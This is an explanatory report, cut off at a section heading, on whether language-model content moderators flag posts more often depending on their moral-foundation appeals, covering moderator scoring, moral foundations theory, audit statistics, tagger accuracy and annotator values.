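# Moral value skew in language-model content moderation

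## Language-model moderators and moral foundations

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a website or app break its rules and what to do about them. Large platforms receive more posts than people can check, so software makes many of the first decisions. A growing share of that software consists of language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A *model moderator* is a language model, or a classifier built on one, that decides whether a post breaks a content rule. A *flag* is a model moderator's decision that a post breaks a rule, whether the platform then deletes the post, hides it or sends it to a person for review.

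Many posts make moral arguments, and people can reach the same position for different moral reasons. Two writers might oppose a law, one because it will hurt children and the other because the state has no business interfering. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, sorts such concerns into *moral foundations*: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. A post that uses one of them to support or condemn something makes a *moral appeal*. A moderator has a *moral value skew* if, for example, it flags posts that appeal to liberty more often than posts that appeal to care, even though both groups break the rules equally rarely. Such a skew is still a hypothesis, since no known study reports flag rates for each foundation.

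### From post to flag

Suppose a town council wants to ban slot machines, and a resident writes, "Nobody at town hall gets to tell grown adults how to spend their own money. Petty tyrants, the lot of them." The post appeals to liberty and ends with an insult. A forum that bans threats and hate speech but tolerates rudeness about officials would allow it.

To check the post with Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter moderator, the forum's software inserts it into a template from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The template starts with a sentence stating the task, followed by a list of banned categories and the conversation that contains the post. It ends with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to give the codes of the violated categories. There are 14 default categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters, and the developer can rewrite them.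 For the slot-machine post, the output might be "safe", or "unsafe" followed by S10, the code for hate.

Behind that word lies a number. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, chose an output format in which "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so that a developer can read a score from the probability of the first one. Google's ShieldGemma works in a similar way. Its prompt states a principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, turns the answer into a score with this formula:

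$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\exp(LL(\text{No})/T)+2\alpha}$$

Here *LL* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, and *T* and *α* are settings. Say the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, the values the team used in its tests, the score is 0.30 divided by 0.90, or about 0.33. Raising either setting moves the score closer to one half.

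The last step is to apply a *threshold*, the score above which the moderator flags a post. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of nine moderation systems and general models, Chance and Chang (2026) set it at 0.5 for ShieldGemma. A post that scores 0.33 passes at that threshold but would be flagged at 0.3. A small difference in scores between two kinds of post will therefore produce a noticeable difference in how often they are flagged only if many scores lie close to the threshold.

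### Dedicated systems, general models and Perspective API

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that checks text and images sent by developers. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false verdict for each of 13 categories, plus an overall verdict called "flagged". In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which counts as a violation, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that custom policies built on them may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

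The developer sends this endpoint no rules. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish those that violate it from those that don't. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". The classifier's accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and reports 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate. Heated political argument is more likely to resemble harassment or hate than sexual content, so the lower figures matter more here, although such figures also depend on how common each category was in the test set.

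Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are also dedicated moderators, but they take their rules in the prompt and have to be trained to follow them. To train Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues started with 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories in the prompt. Both systems are meant to screen conversations with chatbots, and Meta words most of its default categories as things that "AI models should not create". Screening residents' posts on a forum is a different use.

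A platform can also use a general model, such as GPT-4o, instead of a dedicated system, and give it a *policy prompt* containing the written rules and the post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lies between the two approaches. It is a reasoning model with extra training in applying whatever policy the developer supplies, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. It is also slow and needs a lot of compute. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its internal version of the tool examines. A skew in those classifiers would carry through to the second stage, because the larger model examines only the posts they select.

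Perspective API, an older kind of moderation tool, was launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. It takes a short text, without rules or context, and returns a score for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive other people out of the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found problems at nearly every step. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the labelling instructions accepted either one. The score doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is or to the share of people who would object to it, and researchers chose their own thresholds for each study. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers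 rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective. Older findings of biased flagging often concern Perspective and do not automatically apply to its successors. On 300 posts containing slurs, Chance and Chang found that whether a system was purpose-built explained little about which systems could distinguish hostile uses from friendly ones.

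### The foundations and their versions

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out moral foundations theory in 2004. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, list the theory's four basic claims: some moral concerns are innate, culture shapes them, people make moral judgments quickly and by intuition, and there are several moral concerns, which can conflict. The theory describes what people care about, not what they should care about.

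The table defines each foundation and gives an invented post about the slot-machine ban. It shows fairness in two parts, for reasons that follow.

| Foundation | Concern | Example post |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | "Those machines ruin families. Think of the kids." |
| Fairness as equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "The rich streets got a park and we got the slots. Treat us all the same." |
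| Fairness as proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "Bar owners earned that income. The council didn't." |
| Loyalty | Cooperation within the group, competition with outsiders | "Any councillor who sides with the casino chain has betrayed this town." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | "The council has decided. Decent people respect that." |
| Sanctity, or purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "Gambling is filth and it rots the soul." |
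| Liberty | Freedom and resistance to domination | "Nobody at town hall gets to tell grown adults how to spend their own money." |

Researchers call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the "binding" ones, because they hold groups together. Haidt's 2012 book proposed adding liberty to these five to cover the resentment people feel when others dominate them. Liberty often clashes with authority.

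The MFQ-2, a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, split fairness into separate measures of equality and proportionality because a person can want merit rewarded and inequality reduced at the same time. The original questionnaire had 30 items and measured five foundations. Critics objected that it left out concern for equality, and Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) accepted the point in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. They wrote 116 candidate statements for the new version, tested them in stages across 25 populations, and aimed for a final set of 36.

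The MFQ-2 has no liberty scale, though its developers have said, in UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, that they are exploring further domains "such as liberty and property". Until they add a liberty scale, a study built on the MFQ-2 cannot measure how moderators treat posts about liberty, and the lack of findings is not evidence that moderators treat those posts fairly.

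*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports the theory's best-known result. Its four studies examined how relevant people found various concerns to their moral judgments, how they judged statements and scenarios, how they reacted to trading away things they held sacred, and how often religious sermons used foundation-related words. In each study, liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more equally. Later studies have replicated the pattern. If moderators flagged appeals to authority and sanctity too readily, conservatives would probably be wrongly flagged more often than liberals. But these are differences between group averages, and many liberals write about loyalty or purity, so a difference in flag rates between parties would not by itself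 show that moderators treat the foundations differently.

### Disputes over the theory

Critics have concentrated on factor structure, meaning whether people's answers fall into the clusters that the theory predicts. A 2011 validation study by Graham and colleagues found that five clusters fitted the answers better than one or two did, and studies in Sweden and elsewhere had similar results. But Atari and colleagues concede that in all these studies the fit of the five-factor model fell well below conventional standards, and that items meant to measure the same foundation often correlated weakly with one another. A British study by Harper and Rhodes failed to recover the five factors and suggested that two, "compassion" and "traditionalism", might account for the answers.

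Comparing cultures is also difficult because a score has to mean the same thing in each one. Iurino and Saucier tested a 20-item version of the old questionnaire in 27 countries and concluded that it did not meet this condition. In the United States, the answers form two separate clusters, one for care and fairness and another for loyalty, authority and purity, while in Iran all the foundations are densely connected.

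Defenders of the theory disagree about how much to rely on the early evidence. Zangari and colleagues treat the 2011 study as strong support for the theory's universality. Atari and colleagues, a team that includes both Haidt and Graham, point out that the study's participants all answered in English on a Western academic website. This concession deserves more weight than the praise in Zangari and colleagues' survey because it comes from the theory's own side.

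The MFQ-2's developers mainly reply that the old questionnaire may be at fault, since its makers wrote it without input from many cultures. They report that the MFQ-2 performs well on reliability and validity across 19 populations. They add that the theory's founders never insisted on a fixed number of foundations. The first reply is testable, although the evidence here comes from the people who built the new questionnaire. The second is less satisfying, because a theory is hard to refute if its list of foundations can grow or split whenever the expected clusters fail to appear.

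Much of this uncertainty matters little for research on moderation. Sorting posts by their moral appeals requires categories that readers can recognise in a text, whether or not those categories are innate. The two-cluster results do suggest that loyalty, authority and sanctity may be hard to tell apart, so a finding about the binding foundations together may be more reliable than a finding about any one of them.

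### Appeals, values and weightings

The same foundation names can describe a post, a person or a model, and these uses are easy to confuse. A moral appeal is part of a post, and a *moral tagger* (a person, a word list or a model) records which foundations the post invokes. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, had at least three trained people tag each of 16,123 Reddit comments this way.

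An *annotator*, the person who labels posts for training or testing a moderator, can recognise an appeal to purity while caring little about purity. Trager and colleagues gave their annotators the MFQ-2 questionnaire to distinguish the annotators' own moral values from the moral content they labelled. The group's politics and moral values leaned liberal.

In *MoralBench*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked language models to agree or disagree with moral statements and to pick the more moral of two statements. Moral weightings are what a model expresses in its answers to such questions. They never asked the models whether a post broke a rule.

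The slot-machine dispute shows that the annotators and the model can have skewed values without the moderation being skewed, and vice versa. Suppose every annotator cares a great deal about harm and hardly at all about liberty, and the model's questionnaire answers lean the same way. The forum's rule bans threats and hate speech. The "petty tyrants" post may irritate the annotators, but it threatens nobody, so they mark it permissible, as they do the post about ruined families. A moderator that learns well from those labels gives both posts a score of 0.1 and flags neither, so there is no skew. Now suppose the annotators and the model have perfectly even values, but the word "tyrant" occurs mostly in abusive posts in the training data. People who appeal to liberty complain about tyrants more than people who appeal to care do. The moderator gives the liberty posts a score of 0.6, above the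 threshold of 0.5, so it flags permissible liberty posts but not permissible care posts.

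## How to measure whether moral appeals change flag rates

Comparing flag rates can mislead someone checking whether a moderator over-flags posts that make a particular moral appeal, because posts with different appeals may break the rules at different rates. Suppose a moderator catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permissible posts, whatever the appeal. If 2% of care posts and 10% of loyalty posts break a rule, it will flag 6.5% of the care posts and 12.5% of the loyalty posts, even though its error rates are the same for both.

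How often posts break the rules seems to vary with their moral content. *MFTCXplain* (2025) is a dataset of tweets in four languages, labelled for both hate speech and moral content. Hateful tweets rarely lacked a moral label, and within each moral foundation they were labelled with its "vice" (such as betrayal) more often than its "virtue" (such as loyalty).

### Error rates for each foundation

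The false positive rate avoids the problem by leaving out posts that break a rule. For an appeal *a*, it is

$$\text{FPR}_a = \frac{\text{permissible posts with appeal } a \text{ that the moderator flags}}{\text{all permissible posts with appeal } a}$$

The skew between appeals *a* and *b* is then a difference or a ratio:

$$D = \text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\text{FPR}_a}{\text{FPR}_b}$$

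If the two rates are equal, their difference *D* is 0 and their ratio *R* is 1. Fairness researchers compare groups of people in the same way. *Aequitas* (2018), an audit toolkit, computes error rates for each group, and *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes both the difference and the ratio. An audit that reports only the ratio can make a rare problem look common. Rates of 9% and 4% give an *R* of 2.25, and so do rates of 0.9% and 0.4%, but *D* is 5 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. That is 50 extra wrongly flagged posts per thousand compared with 5.

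An auditor can apply the same difference and ratio to the false negative rate (FNR), the share of rule-breaking posts with a given appeal that the moderator fails to flag. The two error rates together can distinguish a moderator that is stricter with authority posts from one that is less accurate on them. A stricter moderator will wrongly flag more permissible authority posts and miss fewer violations, while a less accurate one will make both errors more often. *Beyond Hate* (2026) compares the two rates for whole moderators, to see whether they lean towards over-moderation or towards missing harmful content. An auditor can do the same for each foundation. To compare two moderators, the auditor can subtract one skew from the other, as *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) does with false positive gaps between groups of people.

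False positive rates can differ between groups of posts even when a moderator's scores are accurate. Suppose a moderator flags every post it scores above 0.5, and that 60% of the posts it scores at 0.6 break a rule, as do 10% of those it scores at 0.1. If 100 of 1,000 care posts score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1, then 850 are permissible, and the moderator flags 40 of those, or 4.7%. If 300 of 1,000 authority posts score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1, it flags 120 of 750 permissible posts, or 16%. The rates differ only because more of the authority posts break a rule. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues from cases like this that unequal false positive rates are no sign of unfairness, and that people who complain of a higher "risk of error" misread what the rate measures.

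A gap in flag rates proves little by itself, but scores can be accurate on average and still depend on the appeal. If posts that appeal to authority break the rules more often, a moderator that has learned this pattern could raise the score of every such post, even the mildest, and its scores would still match the overall violation rates. To detect this, a researcher has to compare posts that differ only in the appeal.

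### When to control for topic

Posts that make different moral appeals differ most obviously in topic. On a hypothetical forum, a moderator flags 40 of 1,000 permissible posts that appeal to care and 90 of 1,000 permissible posts that appeal to authority. The gap of 5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 7.1. But splitting the posts by topic changes the result.

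| Topic | Care posts | Wrongly flagged | Authority posts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 200 | 24 (12%) | 700 | 84 (12%) |
| Everything else | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |

Within each topic the moderator treats the two appeals identically. It over-flags posts about crime, and people who appeal to authority write about crime more often. A topic-adjusted skew averages the gaps within topics,

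$$D_{\text{adj}} = \sum_t w_t\,(\text{FPR}_{a,t} - \text{FPR}_{b,t})$$

where *w* is the share of posts on topic *t*. Here it is zero.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses within the parts. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants (*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2022), but women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) reports a small bias in favour of women after accounting for department.

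Researchers should adjust for topic if they want to know whether the moderator reacts to the appeal itself, which it does not in the invented forum. They should not adjust if they want to know whether people who argue from authority lose more permissible posts, as they do in that forum. The distinction also matters for repairs, because making the moderator more tolerant of appeals to authority would not help the 24 care posts about crime, while fixing its handling of crime would help both groups.

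Whether to adjust for topic also depends on the direction of cause. A burglary in the news may prompt people to write about crime, and the subject may then lead them to appeal to authority. Topic is then a common cause of the appeal and the flag, and failing to adjust for it would attribute the topic's effect to the appeal. But people may also choose to write about crime because they care about authority. In that case the topic lies on the path from their moral concern to the flag, and adjusting for it removes part of that concern's effect. A statistical test cannot determine whether that part should count as skew.

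Adjustment can also remove the effect being measured. In the slot-machine dispute, the moderator flagged liberty posts because they contained the word "tyrant". Comparing only posts that contain the word would erase the gap, even though the appeal leads to the flag through that word. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) warns more generally that holding constant something that the attribute under study affects will bias the comparison. Publishing both the raw gap and the topic-adjusted gap lets readers see how much of the difference topic accounts for.

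### Rewriting the same post

A researcher can remove differences between posts, rather than adjust for them, by writing each post twice with a different moral appeal each time. One version might read, "The council should close the arcade. Its owners are hurting families in this town." The other might read, "The council should close the arcade. Its owners are flouting the law in this town." Both make the same demand, criticise the same people and are about equally rude, but the first appeals to care and the second to authority. People who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that both versions are permissible and match in tone. Matching the tone is hardest for appeals to sanctity, because a word like "filth" is both a moral appeal and an insult.

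Suppose a moderator judges 500 such pairs. It flags only the authority version in 30 pairs and only the care version in 12. In the other 458 it flags both versions or neither, so they carry no information about which appeal it treats more harshly. McNemar's statistic uses only the pairs with different verdicts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7$$

If the appeal made no difference, the 42 pairs would split roughly evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 7.7 less than 1% of the time. The skew is 18 flags out of 500, or 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 6.1. The ratio of authority flags to care flags depends on how many pairs had both versions flagged. If there are 10 such pairs, the moderator flagged 40 authority posts and 22 care posts, a ratio of 1.8. If there are 100, the ratio is 1.2.

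The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but 500 pairs made by putting different names into 50 sentences are closer to 50 observations than to 500. Random variation in the moderator's output also produces mismatched verdicts, in both directions, so the researcher should submit some identical posts twice to see how often this happens.

No known study has run this test on moral appeals, but two studies have used the same design to test other features. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments from news sites, stating that someone had made the comment in a discussion about some subject. Compared with a neutral introduction, one that mentioned politics raised the false positive rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 for GPT-3.5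 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, mentioning Republicans raised the rate by 1.16 points, and mentioning Democrats raised it by 0.38. These are older models and the study used a single template, but the effect sizes are still useful for planning. A test with 500 pairs would probably miss an effect as small as GPT-4 Turbo's, which amounts to a net 13 comments in 5,000.

The other study varied the group that a sentence mentions. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, each written out for seven groups such as women, Muslims and immigrants. For each group *g* they calculated an excess error, which compares the moderator's error on a template with its average error on the same template for the other groups:

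$$\text{Excess}_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(e_{g,t} - o_{g,t}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of templates, *e* is 1 if the moderator gets the group's version of template *t* wrong and 0 otherwise, and *o* is the share of the other six groups' versions that it gets wrong. Using the formula with moral foundations instead of groups would extend the matched-pair test to six versions of each post.

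GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the excess shrank to 3.6 points when the groups were compared on identical templates. Much of the raw gap came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, so the choice of sentences could not have caused that gap. The evidence on false positives is weaker, because only 96 of the 421 templates are harmless and the interval for GLM's matched excess runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points.

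### Corpora with moral labels

Rewritten posts can show that an appeal changes verdicts, but not how often this happens to real users. Measuring that requires real posts with moral labels, and most of those in English come from three corpora. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines all three to train a moral tagger. The Twitter corpus has about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. For the news corpus, each crowd worker highlighted the passages in an article that were relevant to one assigned moral foundation. The Reddit corpus covers US politics, French politics and everyday moral life.

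None of these datasets is a fair sample of what a moderator sees. Moral language was too rare on Reddit for random sampling, so Trager and colleagues drew half of the comments from the 5% that scored highest for moral vocabulary. For US politics and everyday life, they also took only comments with a score of at least 10 from other users, which probably excludes many rule-breaking ones. Some foundations are still scarce. By majority vote, 2,032 comments appeal to care and only 323 to purity. The mix also varies between platforms. Nguyen and colleagues, who counted a label if any annotator chose it, found loyalty in 31% of tweets but 11% of Reddit comments. Comparing loyalty with care in pooled data would therefore partly mean comparing Twitter with Reddit.

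The original labels in all three corpora leave out liberty. Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*, filled part of the gap by having nine people rate each of about 8,700 tweets from the Black Lives Matter and election sets on a scale from liberty to oppression. They lacked the money to do the rest. The raters placed 82% of the tweets in each set on one side or the other, which leaves few neutral tweets for comparison. The scale also described its liberty end as "Liberal", which American raters might well take to mean left-wing. These problems make the labels a weak basis for measuring skew against liberty.

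A study of flag rates also needs to know which posts break the platform's rules, a question on which annotators disagree too.

### How accurate moral taggers are

Platforms have far more posts than people can label, so most studies would rely on an automatic tagger. The simplest kind counts words from a list. Nguyen and colleagues compared three widely used lists and found that the two older ones, with about 600 and 2,000 words, share only 281. One list assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care. An earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage had used a word list and found every foundation except fairness to be prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with their own trained tagger, only loyalty stood out.

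Trained taggers do better, but they lose accuracy on text from a different source than their training data. Trager and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of true appeals that a tagger finds with the share of its tags that are right (1 is perfect). On tweets, a tagger trained on other tweets scored 0.75 for care and 0.54 for purity, while one trained on Reddit comments scored 0.53 for care and 0.28 for purity.

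General language models need no such training, but two papers by the same researchers appear to disagree about how well they detect moral appeals. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reported that models missed 58–90% of appeals to loyalty and sanctity. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) found that models missed 19.4% of moral labels on average, against 52.7% for human annotators, but wrongly added labels more often (16.1% against 10.1%). Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the Reddit corpus in both studies, so its results can be compared.

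| Foundation | Missed, any-annotator labels | Missed, weighted labels | Wrongly tagged, any-annotator labels | Wrongly tagged, weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two papers decide which labels are correct. *The Moral Gap* counts an appeal as present if any annotator saw it. *Beyond Human Judgment* estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the labels accordingly. Suppose one comment in 20 appeals to sanctity, and each annotator catches half of these and wrongly tags 4% of the rest. The probability that a comment contains a real appeal and only the first of three annotators tags it is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or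 about 0.006. The probability that it contains no appeal and gets the same tags is 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.035. A comment with one tag out of three therefore has about a 15% chance of containing a real appeal, and a comment with two tags has about an 81% chance. A model that doesn't tag the one-tag comment is wrong under the any-annotator rule but probably right under the weighted one.

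Neither answer key is neutral. The any-annotator rule counts appeals that an annotator tagged by mistake as ones the model should have found. The weighted method treats the language model as one more annotator, so the model's own tags help determine the answers it is scored against. With only about three people per comment, this gives the model a real advantage. An independent expert sided with the models in most of a selection of disputed cases, but the models seem to have tagged too many foundations in some comments. Claude, for example, tagged all five in a complaint about an indiscreet therapist.

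The prompt also affects error rates. In *The Moral Gap*, a more elaborate prompt cut Claude Sonnet 3.7's miss rate for loyalty on Reddit from 58% to 26%, but raised the share of other comments it wrongly tagged as loyalty from 9% to 35%. On the related task of spotting moralizing language, the models in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) tended to over-detect, marking 59% of 150 texts as moralizing, compared with 49% (73 texts) in the reference.

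In an older and more favourable comparison, *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested models against human coders on the Reddit corpus and ranked GPT-4 first. The result is limited evidence, as Skórski and Landowska object that the study's strict majority rule kept mainly the clear cases.

For measuring skew, variation in accuracy between foundations matters more than overall accuracy, and both papers found a lot of variation. Even with the weighted labels, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 45% of loyalty appeals in the news corpus but only 9% of care appeals. DeepSeek-V3 missed 48% of sanctity appeals and 8% of care appeals. Treating annotators as interchangeable may be part of the problem. When the tagger in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) modelled each annotator separately, its F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for authority and from 0.67 to 0.75 for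 care.

### Tagging errors that create or hide a skew

If a tagger misses authority posts at random, the sample shrinks but the false positive rate among the remaining posts stays about the same. Wrong tags distort the measured rate more, especially for rare foundations. Suppose 2% of permissible posts appeal to sanctity, about the share in the Reddit corpus, and the tagger has Claude's weighted error rates for sanctity from the table. Out of 10,000 posts, 200 appeal to sanctity, and the tagger finds 184 of them but also wrongly tags about 931 others. If the moderator flags 10% of the real sanctity posts and 4% of everything else, the flag rate in the tagged group is about 5%, so the measured skew is 1 point instead of 6.

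Tagging errors can also create an apparent skew where none exists, if they correlate with whatever triggers the flags. Suppose there are 1,000 permissible authority posts, half of them blunt and half mild. The moderator flags 7% of the blunt posts and 1% of the mild ones, or 4% overall, the same rate as for care posts. The tagger recognises every blunt post but only 100 of the mild ones. Of these 600 tagged posts, the moderator has flagged 36, or 6%. Authority posts then appear to be flagged at a rate 2 percentage points higher than care posts, because the tagger missed most of the mild posts, which the moderator rarely flags.

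Some taggers are designed in a way that makes this error likely. The tagger in *Less Is Moral* (2026) first estimates how likely a text is to be hate speech, then uses that estimate to adjust its moral labels. This may improve the labels, but it makes the tagger a poor choice for auditing a hate speech moderator. Asking about moral content can also affect hate labels. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an audit of online hate in Singapore, found that asking about both in a single prompt inflated the number of hate labels, so it used separate calls. Missing data can have the same effect. For example, a commercial filter rejected about a tenth of the tweets in a side experiment for *Beyond Human Judgment*.

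Matched pairs largely avoid these problems because the writer chooses the appeal and needs a tagger only as a check. For real posts, researchers can randomly sample flagged and unflagged posts, have people tag them by hand, and estimate the tagger's errors separately for each foundation. The sample has to include posts that the tagger gave no moral label, or it would miss the mild authority posts in the example above.

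## Annotators' moral values and their disagreements

A false positive rate is measured on posts that people have judged permissible, so it depends on whom the researcher asked. Model moderators are also trained on such judgments. If annotators with different moral values label posts differently, a moderator could come to reflect the values of whoever labelled its training data, and might then treat some moral appeals more harshly than others. This idea comes mainly from two studies, one from 2021 and one from 2023, and newer work has confirmed only parts of it.

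### Care, purity and ratings of offensiveness

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) treated deciding whether a comment is offensive as a moral judgment. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions and took 4,554 English comments from two Jigsaw toxicity datasets. Each participant rated 35 of these comments, plus five harmless ones as an attention check, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and then answered the MFQ-2. Half of the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own.

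Average ratings were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and highest, at 1.19, in the Arab countries. The definition narrowed the regional differences but didn't remove them. Individual differences accounted for far more of the variance in ratings (39.5%) than country (2.9%) or region (0.7%).

The team used mediation analysis to find out whether moral values explain part of the regional gap. A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. Suppose people in one region score a point higher on care than people in another, and each extra point of care raises a rating by 0.1 among people of the same region. Then care accounts for 0.1 of the gap. If the whole gap is 0.4, the other 0.3 has other causes.

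The team tested the six MFQ-2 foundations separately, and only care and purity accounted for a statistically significant part of the regional differences in ratings. The average mediated effects were −0.034 for care and −0.007 for purity (the sign depends on which region is the baseline). Excluding participants from China, who gave unusually low ratings, made both effects somewhat larger. The analysis assumes that values influence ratings but cannot prove it, because participants answered the questionnaire after rating the comments, and something else, such as religious upbringing, might influence both.

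Comparing people from the same country is more informative about annotation. Participants who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 higher, and an extra point on purity was associated with ratings 0.05 higher. A country's average care score had no significant effect. With only 21 countries, this is weak evidence that no effect exists, and the estimate (0.27) was larger than the one for individuals.

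### How much the values explain

A rise of 0.14 is small, equivalent to rating five of 35 comments one step higher and the rest the same. For purity, the equivalent would be about two comments. A one-point difference in care between two people is also large, because most participants scored high on it.

Care also explains little of why some annotators are stricter than others. The ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3, so their variance was about 1.7, of which individual differences made up about 0.67. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, care would contribute only 0.14², or about 0.02, which is 3% of the variance from individual differences.

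Davani and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API. For each extra point in an annotator's care score, agreement with Perspective rose by 0.027. High-care annotators gave higher ratings, and Perspective also scored these comments fairly high on average, so the agreement may reflect strictness rather than a shared concern about harm. The researchers offer a similar explanation for Perspective's weak agreement with annotators in Oceania, who gave low ratings.

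The care result has held up in a stricter analysis of the same data. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) randomly split the annotators into two halves and fitted a statistical model to each. The models included a separate baseline for each annotator and each comment, as well as annotators' traits and linguistic features of the comments, and they shrank weak or uncertain effects towards zero. Care had an effect of its own in both halves, but purity and the other annotator traits did not. No annotator trait had an effect of its own in two other datasets, on offensive language and hate speech, but neither dataset records moral foundations. Nobody seems to have replicated the care result with new annotators and new comments.

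The closest study to a replication is *Just a strange pic* (2025), in which annotators judged the safety of AI-generated images and wrote comments. Comments that expressed care, equality or purity were associated with higher harm ratings, and those that expressed care or purity with lower agreement between annotators. Care and purity therefore appear again, but someone who already finds an image harmful is likely to mention harm when commenting on it.

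If moral values strongly shaped labels, people with similar values should label alike. In *D3CODE*, which presents the 2023 data as a dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) sorted the participants into six clusters by their MFQ-2 answers. For each cluster, they divided the agreement among its members by the members' agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Only one cluster had a ratio significantly above 1, at 1.46. The cluster that endorsed the moral statements least had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another. Grouping annotators by region worked better. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, and three of those remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agreement was low within every group, never higher than 0.18 on a scale where 1 is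 perfect.

A company could not get a morally balanced group of annotators by balancing age and gender. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "canceling", found no significant relationship between its annotators' demographic traits and their scores on five moral foundations.

### Strict on some posts, lenient on others

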